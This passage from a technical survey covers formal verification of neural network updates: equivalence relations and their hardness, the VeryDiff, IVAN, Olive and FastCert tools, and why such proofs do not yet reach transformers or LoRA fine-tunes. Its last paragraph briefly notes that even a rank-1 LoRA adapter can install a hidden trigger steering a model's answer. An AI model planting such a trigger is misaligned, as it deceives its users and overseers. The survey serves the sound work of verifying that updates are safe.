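Two versions of a network can be epsilon-equivalent without being Top-1 equivalent. Suppose the reference model takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs x for class A and 1 − x for class B. An update lowers the first output by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, so the two versions are epsilon-equivalent for ε = 0.05. But at x = 0.51, the reference model outputs 0.51 and 0.49 and chooses A, while the updated model outputs 0.49 and 0.51 and chooses B. Conversely, an update that multiplies both of the reference model's outputs by 10 preserves Top-1 equivalence but not epsilon-equivalence, because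 it never changes the class but moves the outputs by as much as 9. Teuber and colleagues found such mismatches on real digit classifiers, where the result for some problems depended on which relation they checked.

Close outputs guarantee the same predicted class when the reference model's top score has a large enough lead. If every output moves by less than ε, the lead over any other class shrinks by less than 2ε, so the predicted class cannot change where the lead was at least 2ε.

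### The worst case is as hard as verifying one network

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding epsilon-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in NP if, given the right hint, anyone can confirm a "yes" in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Here the NP question is whether the two networks ever differ by ε or more, and the hint is a list of which ReLUs are active. With those states fixed, a standard optimiser quickly finds the largest difference. CoNP contains the same questions with "yes" and "no" exchanged. So the right hint makes it easy to confirm that two networks are not equivalent, but nobody knows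 of a short hint that would always confirm that they are.

The 2021 proof shows that deciding epsilon-equivalence is hard by reducing the standard verification problem to it. The standard problem is to decide whether some input to a network N satisfies a given list of linear conditions on N's input and output, and it is NP-complete. In the reduction, the reference model is N, and the updated model outputs the same as N plus an extra amount d*, which additional ReLUs compute from how well the conditions hold. The construction makes d* at least ε if the input satisfies every condition and less than ε otherwise, so the two networks are epsilon-equivalent exactly when no input satisfies the conditions. A method that always decided equivalence quickly would therefore also verify single networks quickly.

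The extra amount is always between 0 and 2ε, so the outputs of this hard pair are close everywhere. A small extension of the argument shows that the weights can be nearly identical too. If both networks include the additional ReLUs, and the last layer multiplies d* by 0 in the reference model and by 1 in the updated model, the networks have the same architecture and differ in only one weight per output. In the worst case, checking even this small an update is as hard as verifying a whole network.

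Teuber and colleagues proved in the VeryDiff paper that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete, which had been an open question. In their construction, the reference model always chooses class 1, and the updated model chooses class 2 exactly on the inputs that satisfy the given conditions, so finding a change of class means finding such an input. For confidence-based equivalence, they proved only that finding a violation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Their argument for membership in NP fails there because softmax is not linear.

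Unless P = NP, these theorems rule out a method that is fast on every pair of networks. They do not prove that the worst case takes exponential time, and they leave open whether some method is fast on the pairs that developers produce. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied how the difficulty of verifying one ReLU network depends on its depth and number of inputs. A verifier can always check the network's linear pieces one by one, and with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese and colleagues showed that finding a violation is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if they may have any number of layers.

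Practical problems can be far easier than the worst case. For an ACAS network (d = 5, ℓ = 7, n = 50), the formula gives roughly 10⁵¹ pieces. Yet VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 ACAS problems described earlier within two minutes each.

### Why tracking the difference does not help with Top-1 equivalence

To check Top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes k and j. The program finds the largest margin by which the updated model could score j above k on inputs where the reference model predicts k. If that margin is not above zero for any pair, the update cannot change the predicted class.

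Teuber and colleagues ran these proofs in VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope. On 2,400 problems with pruned and retrained digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 1,401 properties with it and 1,433 without it. On 1,199 problems with classifiers that earlier researchers had only pruned, it proved 885 with the zonotope and 895 without. Using the zonotope, VeryDiff also found fewer counterexamples in both sets, and it typically took about a quarter longer on problems that both versions solved.

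The two-output example shows why. A's lead is the amount by which its score exceeds B's, and the update lowers it by 0.04 at every input. To prove that A stays on top, the verifier must show that the updated model's lead is at least 0, assuming only that the reference model's lead is at least 0. From this assumption and the 0.04 drop, it can conclude only that the updated lead is at least −0.04. If the update were a hundred times smaller, the bound would be −0.0004, which is still too low to prove the property. The verifier then has to rely on its separate analyses of the two networks, and it could have used the time it spent on the difference to split the input region more finely.

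Teuber and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. The set of all outputs with which the reference model chooses A extends to the boundary where A and B tie. Enlarging this set by every possible difference between the networks' outputs gives a set that must contain the updated model's outputs, but it also crosses the boundary and so includes outputs that rank B highest. This happens whatever shapes the verifier uses to describe the sets. If the reference model's outputs were some distance from the boundary, the enlarged set could stop short of it.

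### How a confidence threshold creates a margin

A confidence threshold supplies this distance. Suppose the reference model gives class i a confidence of at least δ:

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) ≥ δ

Multiplying by the denominator and collecting the terms with zᵢ on the left gives

(1 − δ) exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ × (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j)

Every term in that sum is positive, so the left side is also at least δ exp(zⱼ) for each single j. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the gap between the logits:

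zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the verifier can assume that the reference model's lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. It only has to prove that the updated model's lead is not negative, so a difference bound is enough if it shows that the lead drops by at most 2.2. At δ = 0.5, the assumed minimum lead is ln 1 = 0, so the bound would have to rule out any drop.

The gap also connects confidence-based equivalence to epsilon-equivalence. If the top logit is 2.2 ahead of every other logit, it stays highest after any update that moves each logit by less than 1.1. In the tests on pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff checked for epsilon-equivalence with ε = 1. If the outputs are logits, a successful proof also guarantees that the two versions predict the same digit wherever the reference model is at least 88.1 per cent confident.

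The gap and the confidence threshold are equivalent with two classes, but with more classes some inputs satisfy the gap and still fall below the threshold. In a five-class network, for example, a lead of 2.2 over each of the other four classes gives a confidence of only 9/(9 + 4), or 69 per cent. The proof is still sound, but it has to cover these extra inputs and may fail on one of them. The set of extra inputs shrinks as δ approaches 1.

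### Particle jets at CERN

Many equivalence proofs cover only a small neighbourhood of one chosen input. Teuber and colleagues wanted guarantees for much larger regions. They tested the confidence-based relation on networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such networks would have to filter events in real time on custom hardware, so developers have a strong reason to prune them.

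Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 16 inputs and five classes. They pruned 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons and trained each pruned network for up to one more pass through the data, which gave 40 updated models. They checked every model on five regions, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations around the average input, and at eight thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999. Each of the 1,600 problems had a ten-minute time limit.

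VeryDiff found a counterexample in 1,427 of the problems. Many of the updates were bad, since 17 of the 40 pruned networks had dropped from about 75 per cent accuracy to below 57 per cent. VeryDiff certified equivalence in 77 problems, and α,β-CROWN did so in 18. On the problems both certified, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

VeryDiff still certified 73 problems without its differential zonotope, so tracking the difference explains little of the gap between 77 and 18. The zonotope did help at the more useful thresholds. For one network with 10 per cent of its neurons pruned, the full tool proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in five minutes, while the version without the zonotope had covered only 19 per cent of the region after ten. The three problems that only the version without the zonotope solved all had a threshold of 0.9999999.

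A guarantee at a confidence threshold of 0.9999999 is very weak. It applies only to inputs with a logit gap of at least about 16, so it covers few inputs and possibly none. α,β-CROWN obtained guarantees for ten of the 40 updated models, but for three of these ten, neither tool could prove a guarantee at any lower threshold.

If no input in the region reaches the threshold, the proof is formally correct but empty. Athavale and colleagues' robustness proofs carry the same risk. As a simple check, TwoSafe tests whether the centre of any of its zonotopes reaches the required confidence. It found such an input for every tested network except the ACAS one, so the ACAS robustness proofs described earlier may be empty. A developer can better judge how useful a certificate is by running the reference model on ordinary data and counting how many inputs exceed the threshold.

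### Updates that are meant to change something

Even pruning, which is supposed to preserve behaviour, changes some answers, so Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove on large parts of the input space. An update that corrects mistakes has to violate Top-1 equivalence on the inputs it corrects. If a developer retrains a digit classifier because it reads some 7s as 1s, a proof that the old and new versions agree on every image would show that the retraining had failed. The statement to prove therefore has to specify what may change, through either the input region it covers or the relation it requires between the two networks' outputs.

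Restricting the region works if simple limits on the inputs describe where the network's behaviour should change. If an update to an aircraft network concerns only intruders within a certain distance, the developer can try to prove equivalence for all greater distances. This doesn't work for an update that concerns only images of 7s, because no simple limits on pixel values separate them from other images.

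The relation can refer to the reference model's answers instead. For the digit classifier, it could require the updated model to answer 1 or 7 wherever the reference model answers 1, and to match the reference model everywhere else. This would suit VeryDiff, which checks each ordered pair of classes separately. Of the 90 pairs, it would skip the one in which the reference model chooses 1 and the updated model prefers 7. The relation would still allow the updated model to misread genuine 1s as 7s, so the developer would have to test for that separately.

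The confidence threshold in delta-Top-1 equivalence also lets the updated model answer differently wherever the reference model's confidence is below δ. An update can therefore correct low-confidence mistakes, but it must repeat confident ones to count as equivalent.

A looser relation for updates could be modelled on the milder robustness property of Athavale and colleagues, which applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. The old and new models could then disagree whenever either is unsure. On a CERN jet classifier, TwoSafe proved the milder property at a threshold of 80 per cent in under a minute, while the stricter one remained undecided after two hours. The looser relation could also be proved with a looser bound on the difference between the two models' outputs. At δ = 0.9, the lead of the old answer would have to fall from at least 2.2 to −2.2 or lower before the update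 violated the relation. However, an updated model that was never confident would always pass.

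## Can the proof for the old network be reused for the new one?

A verifier can reuse part of the old proof. Complete verifiers divide a hard problem into cases, and a division that worked for the reference model often works for the updated model too. The verifier must still check each case again with the new weights. On small image classifiers and ACAS networks, reuse made verification of the updated model about two to four times faster on average. After larger updates, reuse could be slower than starting again.

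This is incremental verification, which allows the update to change more than an equivalence proof does. The updated model only has to keep a particular property of the reference model, such as robustness around an image of a 7, and may otherwise differ from it.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The property to be verified is usually that a weighted sum of the network's outputs never falls below zero. For robustness, this sum is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class.

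The verifier first computes a lower bound on the sum over the whole input region, using approximations for the unstable ReLUs. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If the bound is negative, the approximation also yields a candidate counterexample, and the verifier runs the network on it. A real violation disproves the property and ends the search. Otherwise the bound was too loose, so the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, which makes the bounds tighter. (For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead, as ReluDiff does.)

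The record of these splits is a tree. Its root is the original problem, and every split adds two branches. The internal nodes are the problems that were too hard to settle directly, and the leaves are the ones the verifier settled. The proof is complete when the verifier has proved every leaf.

The size of the tree depends heavily on which ReLUs the verifier splits. It picks them by estimating how much each split will help, and the estimates are often poor. A useless split leaves two problems, each about as hard as the original.

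### How IVAN reuses the tree

Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that saves the tree from the old network's proof. They illustrate it with a network that has four ReLUs and two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output plus 14 never falls below zero. The verifier's first lower bound on that sum is −7, which is too low to prove the property, so it has to split the problem. The final tree has nine nodes (four internal nodes and five leaves), and the verifier computes a bound for each. Verifying the new network from scratch produces the same tree and requires computing another nine bounds.

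The simplest form of reuse starts the new proof at the old leaves. The verifier skips the four internal problems because they were too hard to settle directly for the reference model and probably still are. All five leaves pass with the new weights, so the new proof requires only five bounds.

This shortcut is sound no matter how much the weights have changed. A ReLU is either active or inactive in any network, so the leaves together cover every input for every network with the same architecture. IVAN computes a new bound at each leaf and splits the leaf further if the bound is too loose. A badly chosen tree can therefore slow verification down, but it can't lead to a false proof.

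A tree with n leaves has n − 1 internal nodes, so skipping the internal nodes avoids computing slightly less than half of the bounds. To avoid more, IVAN must shrink the tree. It scores each old split by how much the split raised the lower bound in the branch where it rose less, and removes splits that score below a threshold. In the example, the root split scores below the threshold, so IVAN deletes it, keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the root's, and discards the other branch along with its two leaves. The three remaining leaves all pass, so the whole proof requires computing three bounds.

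IVAN also uses the old scores if it has to split further. It ranks each ReLU by a weighted sum of the usual estimate and the average improvement from splitting that ReLU in the reference model's proof. Used alone, this reordering requires computing five bounds in the example, the same number as plain reuse.

### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested robustness properties on five classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The networks had 512 to 9,508 neurons, and four were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image. The updates quantised the networks to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. IVAN's geometric mean speedup over the same verifier starting from scratch was 2.4 times. On ACAS networks, where both verifiers split the inputs, it was 3.8 times.

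IVAN's largest speed-up was 43 times. In that case it cut a tree of 345 nodes down to one with 14 leaves, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But 83 of the 100 properties on the same network had speed-ups of less than 1.2 times, because their trees were already small. Those 83 took only 16 seconds altogether, so the few hard properties accounted for most of the total time.

Most of the benefit came from shrinking and reordering the tree. Reusing the tree without these changes gave a speed-up of at most 1.64 times in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and quantisation, and in one of them it made verification slower. Ugare and colleagues also tried the warm-start feature of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. This feature is meant for problems that change slightly, but it gave no significant speed-up.

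The gains shrink as the update gets larger. On the five image classifiers, IVAN was 1.87 to 4.43 times faster after 16-bit quantisation and 1.25 to 2.02 times faster after 8-bit quantisation. In a stress test, Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The table shows IVAN's average speed-up, with numbers below 1 meaning a slowdown.

| Classifier | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
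|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10 per cent, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old tree led it to splits that no longer helped. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 per cent test is harsher than ordinary quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning, which often affect some layers much more than others.

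They also proved how large an update can be before the old tree stops working, but only for updates to the last layer. The tree still works if

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ × η)

where E is the weight difference in the last layer and C is the list of coefficients in the property. LB is the lowest bound at any leaf, so it measures how close the old proof came to failing. η is the largest possible size of the list of numbers that enters the last layer. (All sizes here are square roots of sums of squares.) The formula works because the update can move the weighted sum by at most ‖C‖ × ‖E‖ × η, which must not exceed the room that the old proof left.

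For a robustness property, C contains a 1 and a −1, so its size is about 1.41. If LB is 2 and η is 10, the tree works for any last-layer change of size up to 2/14.1, or about 0.14. Within this limit, the developer does not need to run the verifier again, because the old bounds and the size of the weight difference prove the property for the updated model. The theorem does not cover the quantised networks in the tests, in which every layer changed.

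### Finding counterexamples sooner

To prove a property, a verifier has to check every leaf, so the order makes little difference. But if the update has broken the property, one real counterexample ends the search, so it helps to start with a leaf that contains one. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the old tree to choose which leaf to check first.

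The tool, Olive, relies on two signs, a leaf's depth and its bound. A leaf deep in the tree involves fewer approximated ReLUs, so a candidate counterexample found there is more likely to be real. A leaf with a low bound was closer to violating the property in the reference model. The greedy version of Olive checks the deepest leaves first and breaks ties by lowest bound. In the paper's small example, it finds a counterexample at the first leaf it checks, while IVAN finds it at the third.

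The greedy version can search the wrong branch if the update has changed which part of the tree most needs searching. This happens with a second update of the same small network, where the greedy version has to compute six bounds and a balanced version of Olive computes four. The balanced version scores each leaf by its depth and its bound, and adds a bonus for leaves it has searched less, so that it also tries leaves that might turn out to be better than the current best.

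Zhang and colleagues compared Olive with IVAN on 1,445 problems built from five reference models and 15 updated ones. They updated the MNIST classifiers by quantising them or by pruning 7 or 12 per cent of their weights. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, they pruned only 0.1, 1 or 3 per cent and left out quantisation because it could change these networks' behaviour too much. They also chose the robustness properties so that most of the old trees had 100 to 500 nodes. These conditions favour reuse because the updates are small and the old trees contain plenty of information.

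Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with a counterexample and about equally fast on problems where the property held. It therefore helps most when an update has broken the property, which the developer doesn't know before running the check.

### Proof templates

IVAN and Olive save the way a complete verifier divided a problem. A proof template instead saves a set of ranges in the middle of the network, and it speeds up incomplete verifiers.

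Suppose a verifier has shown that whenever the outputs of layer 2 stay within certain ranges, the remaining layers choose the right class. It widens these ranges as far as the proof allows and stores them as a template. For a later query about the same image, it computes the ranges after layer 2 as usual. If they all fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This is useful when one image leads to many queries, for example when a small patch could appear at any of several hundred positions.

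In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) trace proof sharing to two methods from 2022. The first, shared certificates, reuses templates across queries on one network and reduced the computation needed for verification by up to 2.9 times. The second, FANC, carries templates over to an updated model, such as a quantised version. Because the update changes the layers after the template, the old proof no longer covers them, and FANC has to transform the template to suit the new weights. FANC is less general than IVAN, which Ugare and colleagues later developed to give complete answers for a wider range of properties.

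### When templates cost more than they save

Making templates takes time, and so does comparing each query with them. Das and colleagues write the total time for r queries as

t_gen + r × (t_pref + t_match + (1 − ρ) × t_tail)

The verifier makes the templates once, which takes time t_gen. Each query then takes t_pref for the layers up to the template and t_match for the comparison. Only queries that fit no template also take t_tail, the time for the remaining layers. The share of queries that fit a template is ρ.

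If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up over verification without templates is

S = 1 / (1 + g + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

for a network with L layers and a template after layer k. Here g is the cost of making the templates, spread over all queries, and c is the cost of comparing one query with them. Both are fractions of the time for one full verification run.

Suppose a network has seven layers and a template after layer 2, with g = 0.01 and c = 0.10. If 80 per cent of the queries fit, the saving is 0.8 × 5/7 = 0.57 and S = 1/(1.11 − 0.57), so verification is about 1.9 times faster. If only 5 per cent fit, the saving is 0.04 and verification slows down, with S = 0.93. In this example, reuse speeds up verification only if more than about 15 per cent of the queries fit. Moving the template to a later layer usually makes more queries fit but leaves fewer layers to skip. With the template after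 layer 6, S would be only 1.03 even if every query fitted.

Das and colleagues observed both outcomes on MNIST classifiers, using the fixed template positions from earlier work. On a network trained to withstand patches, 87 per cent of the queries fitted and the speed-up was 1.91. On a network trained with ordinary adversarial examples, only 0.5 per cent fitted and the speed-up was 0.91, meaning that verification became slower. The tests aimed to show that an attacker who sets any three pixels to any value cannot change the answer. Within each test, every query used the same unchanged network and let a larger set of pixels vary, sometimes 100 or more, to cover many sets of three at once.

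### Jointly stable neurons

Das and colleagues attribute these differences to which neurons are unstable. If a query fits inside a template, every neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template, because the template's range is at least as wide. A template that covers many queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons. Suppose each query makes 10 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. If they are always the same 10, one template can cover all the queries with only 10 unstable neurons. If 15 queries each have a different 10, the template needs 150. Each unstable neuron adds approximation error, so a template with 150 would probably be too loose to prove anything.

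This suggests measuring the share of jointly stable neurons, those in a layer that are stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. Das and colleagues did so on 12 classifiers with seven layers each. In most of them, the share in the first layer fell steeply as the required fraction rose, and few queries fitted a template there. Later layers had more jointly stable neurons and better template matches. Networks whose training included robustness proofs generally did better than the others.

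However, a high share of jointly stable neurons does not guarantee a match. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, most neurons were jointly stable but few queries matched, because two ranges can lie on the same side of zero without one containing the other.

Das and colleagues then built FastCert, a tool that decides whether to use templates. For each image, it tries one, two or four templates at various layers on a sample of 200 queries, and keeps only the combinations that the running-time formula predicts will save time. Across 48 settings with 750,000 queries each, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed template positions. Where templates did not help, it slowed verification by 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 10.1 per cent for the fixed positions.

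The average speed-up of 1.13 is relative to an older way of using templates. FastCert was up to 2.1 times faster than verification without templates, but the speed-up was 1.08 or less in half of the 48 settings.

### Reuse on a network that stays the same

Some recent work is called incremental but does not involve network updates. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the network fixed and change only the query. When their verifier finds that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to a violation, it records the combination as a conflict. For example, if no violation can occur with ReLU 1 active and ReLU 3 inactive when every pixel may vary by 0.05, none can occur with those states when pixels may vary by only 0.03. The verifier can therefore skip that combination in the narrower query without computing a bound.

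This made the search for the largest safe variation around an image 1.35 times faster on average. In another test, the verifier checked safety conditions for a spacecraft docking system and split difficult input regions into smaller ones. Reusing the conflicts learned on a large region made the whole task 1.92 times faster.

Conflicts cannot be reused for an updated model, because new weights can make an impossible combination possible. The soundness proof by Elsaleh and colleagues requires both queries to concern the same network. IVAN's tree can be reused after an update because it only lists the cases to check, whereas a conflict is a conclusion about one set of weights. The tree also works when the network stays fixed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea to a series of similar robustness queries on one classifier.

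### What the published speed-ups measure

The results differ in what changes between one proof and the next, and in what the reuse competes with.

| Method | What changes | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | The network | The same verifier from scratch | 2.4 (images) and 3.8 (ACAS) on average |
| Olive | The network | IVAN, among others | Faster if there is a counterexample, otherwise about equal |
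| Shared certificates | The query | Verification without templates | Up to 2.9 |
| FastCert | The query | Fixed template positions | 1.13 on average |
| Learned conflicts | The query | The same verifier without saved conflicts | 1.35 and 1.92 on average |

Only the first two rows and FANC concern updated models. IVAN's figures also exclude the time spent verifying the reference model. That is reasonable if the developer has already verified that model, but the verifier must have saved the tree from that proof.

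IVAN's speed-ups are smaller than VeryDiff's median speed-up of 324.5 over α,β-CROWN on the jet classifiers, but they compare verifying a property with and without the old proof, while VeryDiff's figure compares two ways of proving equivalence. If a differential verifier cuts an equivalence proof from an hour to 11 seconds, it is still slower than verifying from scratch for a developer who only needs a property that takes five seconds to verify.

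A reported speedup also depends on the verifier used for comparison. IVAN and its baseline both computed their bounds by solving linear programs on ordinary processors, so the factor of 2.4 measures how much the old tree helped that verifier, not whether IVAN is faster than every other tool. Zhang and colleagues also tested Olive against α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and report a significant advantage over these conventional verifiers.

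Differential and incremental verification can be combined. Ugare and colleagues suggest saving the splits that ReluDiff makes. A developer who compares several updates with the same reference model could then start each equivalence proof from the splits saved in the previous one.

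## How far do these proofs reach towards language models and their fine-tunes?

Proofs about the difference between two networks do not yet cover whole language models. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no differential verifier for a complete transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Researchers have bounded differences within single layers of language models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Other proofs cover larger models but do not bound how a change in the weights affects the model's behaviour.

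### The gap in size

The largest network in ReluDiff's tests had 4,096 hidden neurons, and the largest in IVAN's had 9,508. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. It has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*), or 36,864 in total. The model computes all of them again for every token (a word or word fragment), so a 20-token prompt involves 737,280 neuron values, 180 times as many as in ReluDiff's largest network.

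The input is also larger. GPT-2 turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so a 20-token prompt becomes 15,360 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST image and five for an ACAS input. GPT-2 is itself tiny by current standards. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a reinforcement-learning update to a 70-billion-weight model, which is more than 500 times as large.

### Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers

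Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP. The attention layer passes information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

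In the networks that ReluDiff and VeryDiff handle, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one factor, so it keeps the formulas linear and adds no error. In attention, a query and a key both depend on the input, so their product is not linear. The product xy forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier has to enclose between flat planes. For x and y between −1 and 1, two valid lower bounds are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0, both planes give −1, although the product is 0. At x = y = 1, the second plane is exact and the first is too low by 4.

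A verifier could use both planes and take whichever limit is higher at each point. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which concerns single networks, explains why this does not work for large transformers. The combined limit has a fold where the planes meet, so the verifier has to carry several planes into the next operation, and their number grows exponentially over successive operations.

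For the difference between two models, the rule from ReluDiff still applies:

q′k′ − qk = q′(k′ − k) + (q′ − q)k

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both are uncertain. Suppose that their entries lie between −10 and 10 in the reference model and that an update moves each entry by at most 0.1. The product of two entries can then change by up to 10.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.01. In GPT-2, each attention score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8, so the bound on the change in one score is about 16. In practice most of the 64 changes would probably cancel, but a verifier that keeps only ranges cannot account for this.

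### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax makes such a loose bound much worse because it exponentiates the scores. If one score rises by 16 and the others don't change, that token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e¹⁶, or about 9 million. A verifier with this bound can prove almost nothing about which tokens the updated model attends to. Each weight also depends on all the scores, so the verifier cannot treat the weights one by one as it does ReLUs.

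Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. If n is the number to divide and s the standard deviation, the difference between the two models is

n′/s′ − n/s = (n′ − n)/s′ + n(s − s′)/(s × s′)

A small s is a problem because the last term can then magnify a change in the standard deviation, by a factor of 100 if s and s′ can both be as low as 0.1.

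GPT-2's MLPs also replace the ReLU of older networks with a smooth curve called GELU. Llama and Gemma, two newer families of open models, use gated MLPs that multiply two computed numbers, so the problem with products arises there as well.

### DiffRNN and the price of each new operation

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) showed how much work it can take to support a new operation. It extended ReluDiff's method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The rule for weights carried over unchanged, but the rules for activation functions did not, because recurrent networks commonly use the sigmoid, σ(u) = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ), and the similar tanh function, which have no straight pieces to exploit.

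If the reference neuron receives x and the updated one receives x + d, the verifier must bound σ(x + d) − σ(x). VeryDiff makes a similar substitution for ReLUs, as Athavale and colleagues describe. The difference increases with d, so its minimum occurs at the smallest d and its maximum at the largest. For a fixed positive d, it is largest at x = −d/2 and falls on either side. For a fixed negative d, it is smallest at that point and rises on either side. For d = 0.2, the difference can reach 0.05 if x can be near zero, but only 0.019 if x lies between 2 and 3. The range of x can lie to the left of −d/2, to the right or across it, so with two possible signs for d and two bounds to compute, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. These only have to be worked out once, and the verifier can then compute the bounds by substituting the ranges of x and d.

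Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were harder because they contain gates, which multiply a sigmoid by another computed quantity. The difference in an LSTM's internal state depends on eight variables, too many to work out all the cases in advance. DiffRNN splits the expression for this difference into two parts with four variables each and searches for the extreme values of each part during verification. The search may miss the true extreme, so a solver called dReal checks the result, and DiffRNN widens the limits until the check succeeds.

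Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested DiffRNN on 30 small networks that classified handwritten digits or human activities. They made each updated model by rounding weights from 32 bits to 16. On average, DiffRNN's bounds were 2.73 times as accurate as those of POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, and DiffRNN was 60 per cent faster. Given two identical copies of a network, POPQORN could not prove that their outputs differed by less than 2.0.

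Each product in an LSTM has a sigmoid factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the other factor but never magnify it. In attention, queries and keys have no fixed limits, so either can magnify the other.

More recent extensions have also dealt with one operation at a time. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses VeryDiff to compare an ordinary network with a version whose activation function is a polynomial. This single substitution required a new bound and a proof that it is sound. A differential verifier for transformers would need similar bounds for attention scores, softmax, layer normalisation and the MLP's activation function, all tight enough to use one after another.

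### What a region around a prompt covers

Even a perfect verifier would need a region of inputs, and regions don't suit text well. An image's pixels can all vary slightly, but the smallest change to a text replaces a whole token. Ladner and Althoff describe a region built from synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of all its synonyms, and the region consists of every combination of points from these sets.

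Such a region covers many prompts, but only a negligible share of those a user could write. If a prompt has 20 tokens, each with five interchangeable options, the region covers 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length, so the region covers roughly one in 10⁸⁰. Most of the others are gibberish, but they include every sensible prompt of that length on a different subject.

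The region is too large in another respect, because it includes points between the embeddings that correspond to no text, and the proof has to hold there too. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of Ladner and Althoff's tests. A synonym region will therefore often cross the boundary between two answers, where Top-1 equivalence is hardest to prove. Such a proof also covers the choice of only one token, but a reply may have hundreds, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

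### Does a low-rank update make the proof easier?

A LoRA adapter seems like a promising case, because it changes the model in so few ways. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are the two thin matrices. If the layer receives the list of numbers h, its output changes by BAh, and the size of this change has a simple bound:

‖BAh‖ ≤ ‖B‖ × ‖A‖ × ‖h‖

The size of a list is its length as a vector, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If ‖B‖ = ‖A‖ = 0.01 and ‖h‖ = 10, the output changes by at most 0.001. A developer can compute this bound in moments from the adapter file and a limit on the size of h.

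The layers after the adapter can amplify the change it makes. Each has an amplification factor (a Lipschitz constant), the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If 32 layers follow the adapter and each has a factor of 1.5, the total amplification factor is 1.5³², or about 430,000. A guaranteed limit of 0.001 on the adapter's change then becomes a limit of 430 on the change in the output, which is useless. If each of the 32 layers has its own adapter that adds up to 0.001, the limits sum to about 860. With a factor of 1.1, 32 layers amplify a change at most about 21 times.

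A factor below 1 is hard to prove for transformers. Each block adds its results to its input, a running list of numbers called the residual stream, so the simplest bound on the block's factor is 1 plus the factor of the added part.

This calculation does not use the adapter's rank. In a layer that is 4,096 numbers wide, a rank-16 adapter can move the output in only 16 directions, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to all 16 rows of A. But the rank does not limit how far the adapter can move the output in those directions. Even a rank-1 adapter can install a trigger. Its A measures how strongly the input matches a pattern, and its B adds a fixed vector in proportion to the match, which may push the model towards a particular answer.

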